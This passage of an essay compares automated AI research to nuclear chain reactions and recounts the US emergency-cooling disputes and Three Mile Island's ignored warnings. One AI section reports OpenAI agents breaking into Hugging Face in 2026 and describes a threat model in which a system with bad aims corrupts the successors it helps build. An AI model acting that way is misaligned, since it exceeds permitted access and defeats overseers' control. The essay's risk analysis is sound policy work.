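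The length of a research round also limits how fast research can accelerate once R is above 1. In Burtsev's model, the boost from an improvement takes at least τ × ln 2 ÷ ln R to double, where τ is the length of a round. With the six-month rounds he assumes, doubling takes at least 3.6 years at R = 1.1 and at least six months at R = 2. More spending can bring research closer to this limit but cannot push it past the limit without shortening the round.

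AI research contains both slow and fast feedback loops. Ord's examples range from decades for a new way of making chips, through months for a better training method, to seconds for a change in the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. As long as substantial progress requires the slow loops, they limit its pace, much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor.

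The nearest equivalent of prompt criticality would be a state in which the fast loops could sustain progress by themselves. Ord finds this very unlikely for scaffolds, because a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would soon run out of useful changes. A stronger candidate is improving a model after its main training, which Chan, Winter and colleagues discuss in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The paper has more than twenty authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Large training runs can take three months or more, but developers can keep improving a model afterwards, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far this can go. People who fear a runaway too fast to stop would learn more from finding this out than from knowing exactly when R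 passes 1.

### Would amplification give a warning?

The inverse plot that Fermi used to anticipate the critical point would also work for the toy example. The inverse of the total is 0.5 when r is 0.5, 0.1 when r is 0.9, and zero when r reaches 1. If researchers could give AI development a push of known size and add up all the progress that followed, they could in principle make the same plot.

They would have to wait a long time for each point on it. When r is 0.9, reaching nine-tenths of the eventual total takes 22 rounds, or eleven years at six months a round, and r would have changed by then. Fermi needed only one night for each point, and his pile did not change in the meantime.

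Noise makes shorter observations unreliable. After three rounds, the toy model's total is 2.7 if r is 0.9 and 3.3 if r is 1.1, so a 20% error in measuring progress would be enough to confuse a process that will fade with one that will not. Ord says that in every model he examines, tiny differences near the border decide the outcome, and that measurements of intelligence are rough.

AI research also lacks an equivalent of Fermi's steady neutron source, because AI companies have been multiplying their staff and chips every year. Anyone estimating the feedback has to separate its effect from that of the added staff and chips.

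A further difficulty is that AI capability has no natural unit, whereas neutrons can be counted. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose improvement looks steady on the Elo scale that players use, but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. One measure of AI capability has also reached the end of its range, as two of the detectors at Vinca did. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, but Ord notes that its tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work and cannot support estimates beyond that.

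Burtsev accepts that crossing the critical point may go unnoticed. Just above 1, acceleration starts from almost nothing, so the capability curve looks the same as before. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay on automated AI research, adds that outsiders would be slow to react because most people had already lost track of AI progress at its old speed. It compares them to somebody at the roadside, who sees little difference between a car doing 200 miles an hour and one doing 300.

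He therefore wants researchers to measure how much each gain in research ability improves the work on the next one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has a similar criterion, under which a system improves itself recursively if each successor can make a comparable improvement with less work. The dates of improvements alone would mislead, since progress can speed up while every step takes more work, if enough people and machines work in parallel.

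Ord is more pessimistic. He argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude an explosion unless one assumes a particular form for the growth equation, because weak returns at one stage could give way to strong ones later. He is right about growth without limit, but a government deciding what to require over the next two years has an easier problem. An estimate of whether the feedback loop is getting stronger would help it, even without settling what happens eventually.

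### What the measurements show

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, have made such an estimate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. The index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually produces a 1% increase in efficiency. On these figures, the loop sustains its own acceleration if each point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

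They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and believe it has been rising. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of 0.6. In the toy formula, this would eventually multiply outside effort by 2.5, a considerable boost but well short of a runaway.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve, for which published estimates vary widely. If the rate is tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, and everything else stays the same, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7% and today's loop is already above the threshold. If the rate is 2.5-fold, another estimate they list, the requirement rises to about 18%. The 9% figure is at least as uncertain. In one METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4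 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a factor of about four for one of its models. Fermi's estimate of k was off by less than half a percentage point, but the AI estimate is too uncertain to show whether the equivalent number is above or below 1.

Company figures show that AI is quickly taking on more of the work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI has published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes the line as rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 by late August.

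R depends on how much better the next system becomes as a result of AI's work, so neither number measures it. The first measures how much of the work AI does, and the second measures what it costs. A company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI and gain little if that quarter was routine, or if a shortage of chips was already delaying its experiments.

A METR test came closer to measuring research output. It used a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each. They made only small contributions, though newer models may do better.

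*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that does AI research to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison is right, early measurements could overstate how much AI research speeds itself up, because the easy gains come first.

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, though they think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They focus mainly on what happens after full automation, when progress would accelerate only if a ratio called the returns to research effort exceeded 1. Earlier work on three areas of AI research put this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5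 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

That speed depends on the ratio's small excess over 1, and the ratio is hard to measure. Two of the three uncertainty ranges extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Cunningham and colleagues' rough value for the return to research is exactly 1, which would put a fully automated laboratory right at the critical point. Chan and colleagues also point out that the historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the apparent return to research may have come from adding chips, and with a fixed stock of chips the ratio would be lower. However, most estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise the ratio.

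AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report to governments and outside auditors what fraction of research contributions AI produces, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They would also require companies to report incidents and how they supervise these systems. Ord would add generation times. These reports would provide much of the data needed to estimate Burtsev's number, except the transfer of improvements between companies, which somebody would have to work out by comparing the reports.

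Reporting is far less burdensome than a halt, but it removes little risk by itself. It is useful because it helps a government judge whether stronger measures are worthwhile. Chan and colleagues also discuss some of these measures, including limits on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. They acknowledge that such powers would delay benefits and that a government could abuse them by slowing every company except a favoured one.

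### Limits, and danger without a threshold

The feedback loop may never reach the critical point of 1. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and if bigger AI systems need proportionally bigger experiments, a million automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data available would then rule out an explosion driven by software alone. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way, since researchers can already predict some results for large systems from very small ones.

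The part of the work that AI does not speed up can also limit a loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one step to almost nothing, the whole process becomes at most twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the harder step.

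The benefit of adding researchers is just as uncertain. In the essay on recursive self-improvement, guesses about the effect of a tenfold increase in research staff range from efficiency gains coming ten times as fast as now to 20% faster, or even no new discoveries at all.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models that treat cheaper AI as equivalent to better AI. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If this is wrong, running more copies of a mediocre system adds less than the models predict. But as Chan and colleagues observe, a more capable system adds more, so the objection does not clearly favour either side.

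These doubts weaken the case for precautions against a sudden takeoff, but they matter much less for precautions against loss of control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might make loss of control more likely. Chan and colleagues describe one way this could happen: a system with bad aims corrupts the successors it helps to build. That requires AI to do the work with little supervision, but R need not exceed 1. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when the loop was still well short of sustaining itself by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

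Faster research can cause trouble even below the critical point. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast and that the acceleration then stops. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and regulators, safety researchers and the companies' managers would have a tenth of the time to deal with each new capability.

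## Emergency cooling in American reactors, 1965–1978: specialists against regulator and industry

The nuclear dispute that most resembles today's argument over AI began in the mid-1960s, when specialists advising the American government came to doubt a safety system that manufacturers considered adequate. The system was meant to cool a reactor's core if the largest pipe carrying water to it broke. The water is hot and under high pressure, so much of it would flash to steam and escape through the break. Losing the water would stop the chain reaction, but radioactive decay would go on heating the fuel. To prevent a meltdown, the emergency system had to cover the core with fresh water within a minute or so.

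Delay makes the fuel harder to cool. The fuel sits in tens of thousands of thin zirconium alloy tubes. As the tubes heat up, they swell and narrow the gaps that the emergency water must flow through. At higher temperatures the zirconium reacts with steam, giving off hydrogen and more heat. It also turns brittle, so the tubes may shatter into a heap that water cannot easily cool.

Engineers had accepted the risk that emergency cooling would fail because they trusted the containment to hold even a molten core. They lost that confidence as reactors grew. The second reactor at Indian Point, near New York, would be three times as powerful as the first, and manufacturers were not enlarging their containments in proportion. In a plant of that size, a molten core might melt through the concrete floor, or a steam or hydrogen explosion might break the building open, so public safety now depended on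 the emergency cooling.

### An untested system

Congress had made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both licensing and promoting reactors. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, traces the committee's doubts through the agency's internal records.

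In 1965 the committee warned that the steel vessel around a core might burst. The following summer it asked what would happen if a core melted, and neither General Electric nor Westinghouse had a satisfactory answer. Members drafted a letter calling for more reliable emergency cooling and for designs that could survive a meltdown if that cooling failed. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, feared the letter's effect on the industry and asked them to delay it while a task force studied the problem. They agreed, though some protested that they had approved two new reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out.

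Half of the task force's twelve members came from industry. In its October 1967 report, the task force conceded that a molten core might breach the containment, but judged the existing emergency cooling reliable enough. The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no indication of the findings.

The committee, the AEC and the manufacturers all thought a meltdown very unlikely. They disagreed about how much evidence they needed before relying on that judgment. The evidence was supposed to come from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) in Idaho, where researchers would drain the coolant from a working reactor. In January 1964 the AEC expected to run the decisive test by the winter of 1968. By mid-1965 the expected date had slipped to April 1969, and by early 1970 it had slipped to late 1974.

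Part of the delay was justified, because in 1967 the AEC changed the experiment's purpose from letting the core melt to testing emergency cooling. But the contractor managed the work badly, and the AEC gave priority to developing the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes. The AEC's yearly spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million. Meanwhile, utilities were investing tens of billions of dollars in plants that relied on the untested cooling systems.

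### The Idaho tests and the interim rules

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small preliminary tests. They heated a model core electrically, let its water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found that fuel tubes could swell by more than 100%, whereas industry experiments had suggested a maximum of 60%. The tubes also became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F (about 1,370°C) or 35 minutes at 1,950°F (about 1,070°C), although manufacturers said that they would not fail below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C).

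As Walker recounts, the AEC tried to keep these results quiet and at first did not even tell the congressional committee that oversaw it. The Washington Post reported the Idaho tests in May 1971. In June, before its own experts had finished studying the matter, the AEC issued interim rules. Utilities had to show by calculation that the tubes would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) after the worst pipe break, assuming that any emergency water injected while the coolant was still escaping would be lost. Some plants would have to run at lower power to comply, with estimated reductions ranging from 2% at Indian Point to 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida.

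The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, replied in July that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licences. Its main investigators were Henry Kendall, a physicist who had just begun to study reactor engineering, and Dan Ford, an economist in his twenties. When they visited Oak Ridge that November, they were surprised to find that the laboratory's specialists largely agreed with them.

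### What the hearings brought out

Local licensing boards had started to question the interim rules, so the AEC moved the argument into a single national hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups (Ford and Kendall, 1974). The coalition had little expertise of its own, but it could cross-examine the government's experts and ask whether they believed the official position.

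Many specialists doubted the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules on emergency cooling. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), the online copy of a 1970s account that sides with the critics, quotes their hearing testimony at length. Morris Rosen, who had headed the AEC branch that assessed emergency cooling, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had advised before the rules came out that nobody could predict the system's performance well enough to license reactors on it. Colmar told the hearing that the rules were "a triumph of hope over reason" and that some reduction in reactor power was desirable until better experiments were available. The AEC had stopped paying for the fuel-tube research of P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist, in June 1971. He said many colleagues shared his concerns, and he read out 28 names when asked to back this up.

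Norman Lauben, who had served on the task force that wrote the rules, explained that a system that met them might not prevent a meltdown if one quantity in the calculations were 20% lower, which was within the error of measurement. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed and considered the rules cautious enough. When the coalition's lawyer asked which of them understood that area better, Hanauer said Lauben did.

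The hearing also showed why so little of this had reached the public. Milton Shaw ran both reactor development and safety research at the AEC. Curtis Haire, who managed the Idaho safety programme, testified that Shaw's office reviewed his laboratory's reports and that the laboratory virtually had to drop any discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice as keeping speculation out of factual reports. Rosen had lost his post just before the hearing, and Haire later lost his, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

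The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards stayed away from the rule-making hearing. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a letter to the AEC's new chairman, its members insisted that the public should receive their advice only as written reports expressing a consensus. Hanauer admitted under questioning that the three members who knew most about emergency cooling had concerns about the rules, which such reports would not have shown.

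This is good evidence that doubt was widespread among specialists, but not that they expected the cooling to fail. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote that his group was "not certain" the rules would provide the assurance the AEC claimed. Rittenhouse listed only people who had reservations. The prediction of failure came mainly from the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose members knew the least about reactors.

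### The industry's case

Manufacturers could point to large differences between the Idaho apparatus and a power station. The model core was 9 inches long, while a real one was 144 inches. The model also had a single cooling loop, so water entering it could easily escape through the break. A commercial reactor had two to four loops, and water from the intact loops might still reach the core. Other experiments, including tests of sprays that cool the core from above, had gone as expected.

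They also argued that the official calculations were pessimistic at every step. The calculations assumed that the largest pipe would snap completely and instantly, that no emergency water would reach the core until the original coolant had escaped, and that every fuel rod would be as hot as the hottest. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on safety research, complained that researchers were simulating a break that would not occur, because "things don't break that way".

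The AEC's regulatory staff took the failed tests more seriously than the manufacturers did, but thought that further research would settle the remaining questions and that reactors could safely run in the meantime. In a passage that the D.C. Circuit (1975) later quoted, the Commission said that it did not claim "assurance" as an absolute and that the proper standard was "reasonable assurance". In its short history of nuclear regulation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the AEC complained that critics had exaggerated the problem, and faults the AEC for acting hastily to protect public confidence when it could have admitted that the problem might be significant.

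The industry was right about the scale of the tests. But the AEC had run them to check the computer programs that predicted how emergency cooling would work, and the programs had not predicted that the water would miss the core. Engineers have less reason to trust a program on a complicated reactor if it is wrong about a simple model, however the real reactor would behave.

The argument from pessimistic assumptions has a similar weakness. A calculation can be cautious about most quantities and still give a dangerously optimistic answer because of a single one. Lauben claimed to have found such a quantity. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge and a supporter of nuclear power, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted very elaborate calculations that nobody had checked against full-scale experiments.

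In December 1973 the AEC replaced the interim rules with stricter ones. It lowered the limit on tube temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and added a 17% limit on how much of a tube's thickness steam could oxidise.

### What LOFT found

LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978, about a decade later than the AEC had planned in 1964. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. Later tests in the series also supported the view that the calculations erred on the safe side.

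LOFT produced 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth as much as a large power reactor, so the result left some doubt about whether emergency cooling would work as well at full scale. It was still far better evidence than the 1970 experiments, because it came from a working reactor with real fuel. It is strong evidence against the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement that emergency cooling was likely to fail.

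LOFT's success in 1978 does not count against the specialists who had said earlier that the outcome was unknown. When the AEC cancelled the fuel-tube experiments in 1971, Cottrell protested that "no one really knows what will happen" in a core that loses its coolant, which was true at the time. The committee's worries in 1966 had since led manufacturers to strengthen the emergency systems, so LOFT did not show that those worries had been groundless.

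A timely test of emergency cooling would have served both sides, whether or not the cooling proved faulty. Had LOFT run in 1969, a good result might have spared the industry much of the public fight and the reductions in power, while a bad one would have let engineers correct the design before utilities built dozens of large plants to it. The precaution that most of the specialists wanted was also cheap. In 1971 an AEC official told Congress that the safety programme needed another $30 or $40 million. Utilities were investing several times $10 billion, so the extra money was well under half a percent of their investment.

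### Hanauer and Hendrie

In September 1972, while the hearing was still going on, Hanauer himself proposed a much more expensive precaution. In an internal memorandum, *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (Hanauer, 1972), he recommended that the AEC discourage a type of containment used by both General Electric and Westinghouse. These containments force escaping steam through a pool of water or over ice, which condenses the steam and lowers the pressure. The building can then be smaller and weaker than an ordinary "dry" containment, which must withstand the full pressure.

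Any steam that gets past the water or ice adds pressure that the building may not be able to withstand. Valves connect the two parts of most of these containments, and one stuck valve could let enough steam through to overload the structure. Inspectors had recently found five such valves stuck partly open at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, where the instruments had failed to show this. Hanauer added that the AEC and General Electric had misread the supporting experiments for ten years. He also warned that a smaller building reaches a dangerous concentration of hydrogen sooner.

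He proposed that the AEC refuse such designs only in applications filed after a future date, perhaps two years after it adopted the policy. He didn't propose closing any plant. He also doubted that the smaller containments saved much money once all the costs were counted.

Joseph Hendrie, a senior AEC official who became chairman of the agency's successor in 1977, replied five days later. Hendrie (1972) called the idea attractive in some ways and praised the "brute simplicity" of dry containments. But he wrote that the whole nuclear field had accepted pressure suppression, and that reversing that policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". He said a reversal would cast doubt on plants already running and might make it impossible to license others under review.

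Hendrie was answering a broader proposal than Hanauer had made, and his note gives no technical reason to think Hanauer wrong. But Hendrie's fear was realistic. If the AEC had declared the design unacceptable for 1975, lawyers would have asked at the next hearing why it was acceptable for 1972. A precaution therefore becomes more expensive with every plant the regulator approves that has the feature in question. Questioning pressure suppression when General Electric first proposed it would have cost far less.

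After members of Congress took up the memorandum, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor, published a technical answer in 1978, *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments*. Utilities kept using the design. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, all 35 boiling-water reactors operating in the United States in 2011 had pressure-suppression containments, and nine other reactors used ice to suppress pressure.

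The accident at Three Mile Island gave some support to Hanauer's concern about hydrogen. The plant's dry containment survived a hydrogen burn that raised the pressure by about two atmospheres. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that some other existing containments would not have withstood it, and singled out the ice-condenser designs as weak.

### The warnings that nobody retells

Journalists returned to Hanauer's memorandum in March 2011 because reactors with this kind of containment had just failed at Fukushima. The Center for Public Integrity's *Reactors at heart of Japanese nuclear crisis raised concerns* says the AEC "considered and disregarded" his advice. Without the tsunami, few people outside the industry would know his name. His case illustrates the selection problem, which is that accident histories leave out false alarms.

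Suppose specialists raise fifty serious warnings, and two of the accidents they warned about then happen. An investigator who starts from the accidents will find a warning before each one and conclude that the experts always knew, but an official who received all fifty warnings would have seen only one in twenty-five come true. That rate may still justify paying for a test, but not closing an industry.

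The committee's 1965 warning that reactor vessels could burst is among those now forgotten. Industry spokesmen were openly hostile to it. One asked, "Do they know something we don't know?", and a manufacturer said the chance of a massive failure was already zero. The AEC nevertheless issued detailed standards for building and inspecting vessels in 1967. An industry group called some of them impossible to meet. Walker reports that by July 1968 most of the committee was satisfied with the progress on quality, though it still wanted extra protection for plants near cities. No vessel at a commercial power station has burst since.

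Nobody can say with confidence whether that warning was a false alarm or a success. The vessels might have held anyway, or better welding and inspection might have prevented a disaster. When engineers remove a danger in time, the warning about it is wrongly counted as a false alarm. Emergency cooling is an unusually informative case because a test settled much of the question, so the evidence doesn't depend on an accident or on decades without one.

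### Insurers as a second signal

Insurers judge danger before an accident happens, and they lose money if they get it wrong. In the 1950s they would provide only $60 million of liability cover for a reactor. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident it considered could cause up to $7 billion of damage. Manufacturers and utilities would not go ahead with so little cover, and that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover. The Act also limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, so victims of a $7 billion accident could have recovered at most 8% of their losses.

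The insurers' caution is better evidence of the size of the possible harm than of its probability. If the $7 billion accident had one chance in a million of happening each year, the average loss would be $7,000 a year, a trivial premium. But no insurer could have paid the claim, and none had enough experience of reactors to know whether one in a million was right. In the inequality that weighs p × r × H against the expense of a restriction, the insurers gave evidence that H was large and that p was unknown. The cap then meant that nobody had to price the risk of damage above it.

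In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose adapting nuclear liability for frontier AI. They accept that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself, but they think a cap can persuade companies to adopt strict safety practices voluntarily. They suggest that a federal body certify those practices. AI companies would document how they deal with risks, including the trade-offs they make and their reasons.

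Price-Anderson is weak support for the voluntary part of this proposal. Reactor operators needed a licence whether or not they wanted the cap, so their safety practices reflect what regulators demanded more than what the cap encouraged. The cap had been in force for more than a decade when the AEC let LOFT fall behind. A limit on liability may also reduce a company's interest in preventing the largest accidents, since the company pays no more for them than for accidents that just reach the limit.

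This history gives more support to the proposal for documentation. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts do not always accept common practice as a defence. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio, even though most tugs had none. Hendrie's main argument for pressure suppression was that everyone in the field accepted it. A duty to record safety trade-offs and the reasons for them would have required him to explain in 1972 why that acceptance was enough.

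## Three Mile Island, 1979: the same fault eighteen months earlier

The dispute over emergency cooling was about a break in a plant's largest pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American power reactor, began with a much smaller leak, through a relief valve that stuck open. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, and its operators had made the same mistake.

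### Davis-Besse, September 1977

Davis-Besse, a power station near Toledo, Ohio, has a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox, which also supplied Three Mile Island. The water that cools the core in these reactors is at 500 to 600°F (260 to 315°C), and only high pressure stops it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, controls the pressure, as Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks open, operators can shut a second valve, the block valve, in the same line.

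On 24 September 1977 the reactor lost the supply of water to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the core. The coolant heated and expanded, and the relief valve opened. It stayed open after the pressure had fallen. Emergency pumps were injecting water, but the operators interfered with the injection because the gauge showed the pressurizer filling.

The operators drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate gauge. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer and out through the open valve. The level in the pressurizer therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to worry about the opposite problem, which they called "going solid", when the pressurizer fills completely with water. Without a cushion of steam, a slight warming can raise the pressure sharply.

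After about 20 minutes the crew closed the block valve, and the core was unharmed. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, so there was little decay heat to boil the water away. At full power there would have been roughly ten times as much.

### Warnings that got no answer

Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, suggested in November 1977 that the company tell its customers when to leave the injection pumps running. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly given their training. But that training was based on the assumption that the level and the pressure would fall together in a leak, which the incident at Davis-Besse had just disproved.

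Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the matter three months later. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) told the licensing manager that after a small leak the pumps had to run at full flow until they could keep up with the heat from the core. He wanted operators to decide when to cut the flow by checking temperature and pressure, which show how close the water is to boiling. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, later quoted Dunn's view that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the water would have dropped below the top of the core, with possible damage to the fuel.

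Dunn sent a revised version a week later. In August 1978 another manager asked Babcock & Wilcox's plant designers whether Dunn's rule might make the system go solid. The question was reasonable, but the designers had not settled it by the time of the accident, and the company had sent out no new instructions.

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, reached much the same conclusion by analyzing small leaks on paper. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply and never told the utilities about it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also had his analysis, and in January 1978 one of its officials pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. The NRC did not notify the utilities either.

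James Creswell, an NRC inspector in the Chicago region, investigated events at Davis-Besse and spent about a year pressing his concerns on the utility, the manufacturer and his own superiors. When that failed, he went to two of the five NRC commissioners, who met him on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

### The accident

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was running at 97% power when its main feedwater pumps stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March. The cause was probably a fault in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not get through because someone had left two valves shut, perhaps during a test two days earlier.

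The pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and within about eight seconds the control rods had stopped the chain reaction. The pressure fell, but the valve stayed open. The control room light that was meant to show an open valve went out anyway, because the utility had wired it to the signal to close the valve and not to the valve itself. The utility had installed the light after the valve stuck open the year before.

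About two minutes in, the injection pumps started automatically. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. After about eight minutes the operators found the shut feedwater valves and opened them, but the leak continued.

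For more than an hour, the main coolant pumps kept a mixture of water and steam moving through the core, which carried off enough heat. The mixture made the pumps shake, so the operators turned them off to prevent damage, shutting down the last pair about 100 minutes into the accident. The steam and water then separated, and the top of the core was soon dry. The crew finally closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., but they did not restore full injection, and the fuel kept overheating.

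| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 9% | 97% |
| First failure | Loss of feedwater | Loss of feedwater |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Pressurizer | Level rose, pressure fell | Level rose, pressure fell |
| Operators | Interfered with injection | Cut injection by over 90% |
| Block valve closed after | About 20 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
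| Core | Undamaged | About half melted |

Nobody knew in 1979 that half the core had melted. An NRC study of the time put the melted fuel at between nothing and a few tens of tons. In the 1980s, engineers lowered cameras and tools into the reactor vessel and found how much had melted. They also found that some 20 tonnes had run down to the bottom of the vessel without breaching it.

The containment also mostly held. The Kemeny Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about half a million times as much stayed in the cooling system. It estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, but the owners never restarted the damaged reactor.

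According to the commission, the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the injection pumps alone, which was Dunn's advice. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defends the crew in his account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

### Why nobody passed the warning on

The people who understood the danger did not run reactors. Dunn could write to his own managers but not to the operators, and the managers who could write to the operators had to satisfy other departments first. The Kemeny Commission concluded that his warning could have prevented the accident but "fell between the cracks." Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers, so each utility could treat its own stuck valve as an isolated fault.

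Official categories also made the problem look minor. The NRC required quality checks only on equipment it classed as "safety-related", which did not include the relief valve. In licensing, the NRC concentrated on large pipe breaks, the subject of the 1972 and 1973 hearings. The utility and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen in the containment would not matter for weeks after such a break, but after this small leak, enough hydrogen built up to burn within ten hours.

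The government's own Reactor Safety Study, which the Atomic Energy Commission published in draft in 1974, rated small leaks as much more likely than large breaks and capable of the same consequences. It was the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, meaning that it estimated how often accidents would happen by multiplying the probabilities of the failures that lead to them. The Kemeny Commission calculated from the study's figures that the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 or so reactor-years it had accumulated. *Three Mile Island* (1980), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

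Acting on Dunn's memorandum would have cost very little, since it required only a few letters and some training, and no plant had to close or reduce its power. Suppose there was one chance in a hundred of another stuck valve leading to a meltdown, new instructions would have halved it, and a meltdown would cost $1 billion. Then p × r × H is $5 million, far more than the cost of the letters and training.

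A letter with new instructions might not have been enough, however. The utility misread a 1978 Babcock & Wilcox analysis of small leaks and copied the misreading into its emergency procedure. Its rules also told operators to close the block valve when the pipe behind the relief valve got hotter than 130°F, but they had left the valve open for weeks while the pipe was above that temperature. Reports from other plants went first to analysts with no nuclear background, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on them. New instructions would still clearly have been worth sending.

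Dunn's memorandum is easier to pick out in hindsight than it was at the time. The NRC received about 19,400 reports of plant events between 1969 and 1979, nearly five a day, and most were of no consequence. Even so, a reader then could have recognised that Dunn was describing something that had already happened and explaining how the operators had gone wrong, and that Michelson had reached much the same worry by a different route.

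### Putting a number on a near miss

A precursor is an event that contains part of the sequence leading to a severe accident but stops short of it. In 1978, a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study recommended that the NRC analyse precursors systematically. The agency set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979 (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

The programme's analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, called the conditional core damage probability. For example, if a relief valve sticks open, the crew might have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to close the block valve in time and a 1 in 10 chance of then cutting the injection. The probability would be 1 in 100. What happened next does not change this probability, so it can be high even for a harmless event.

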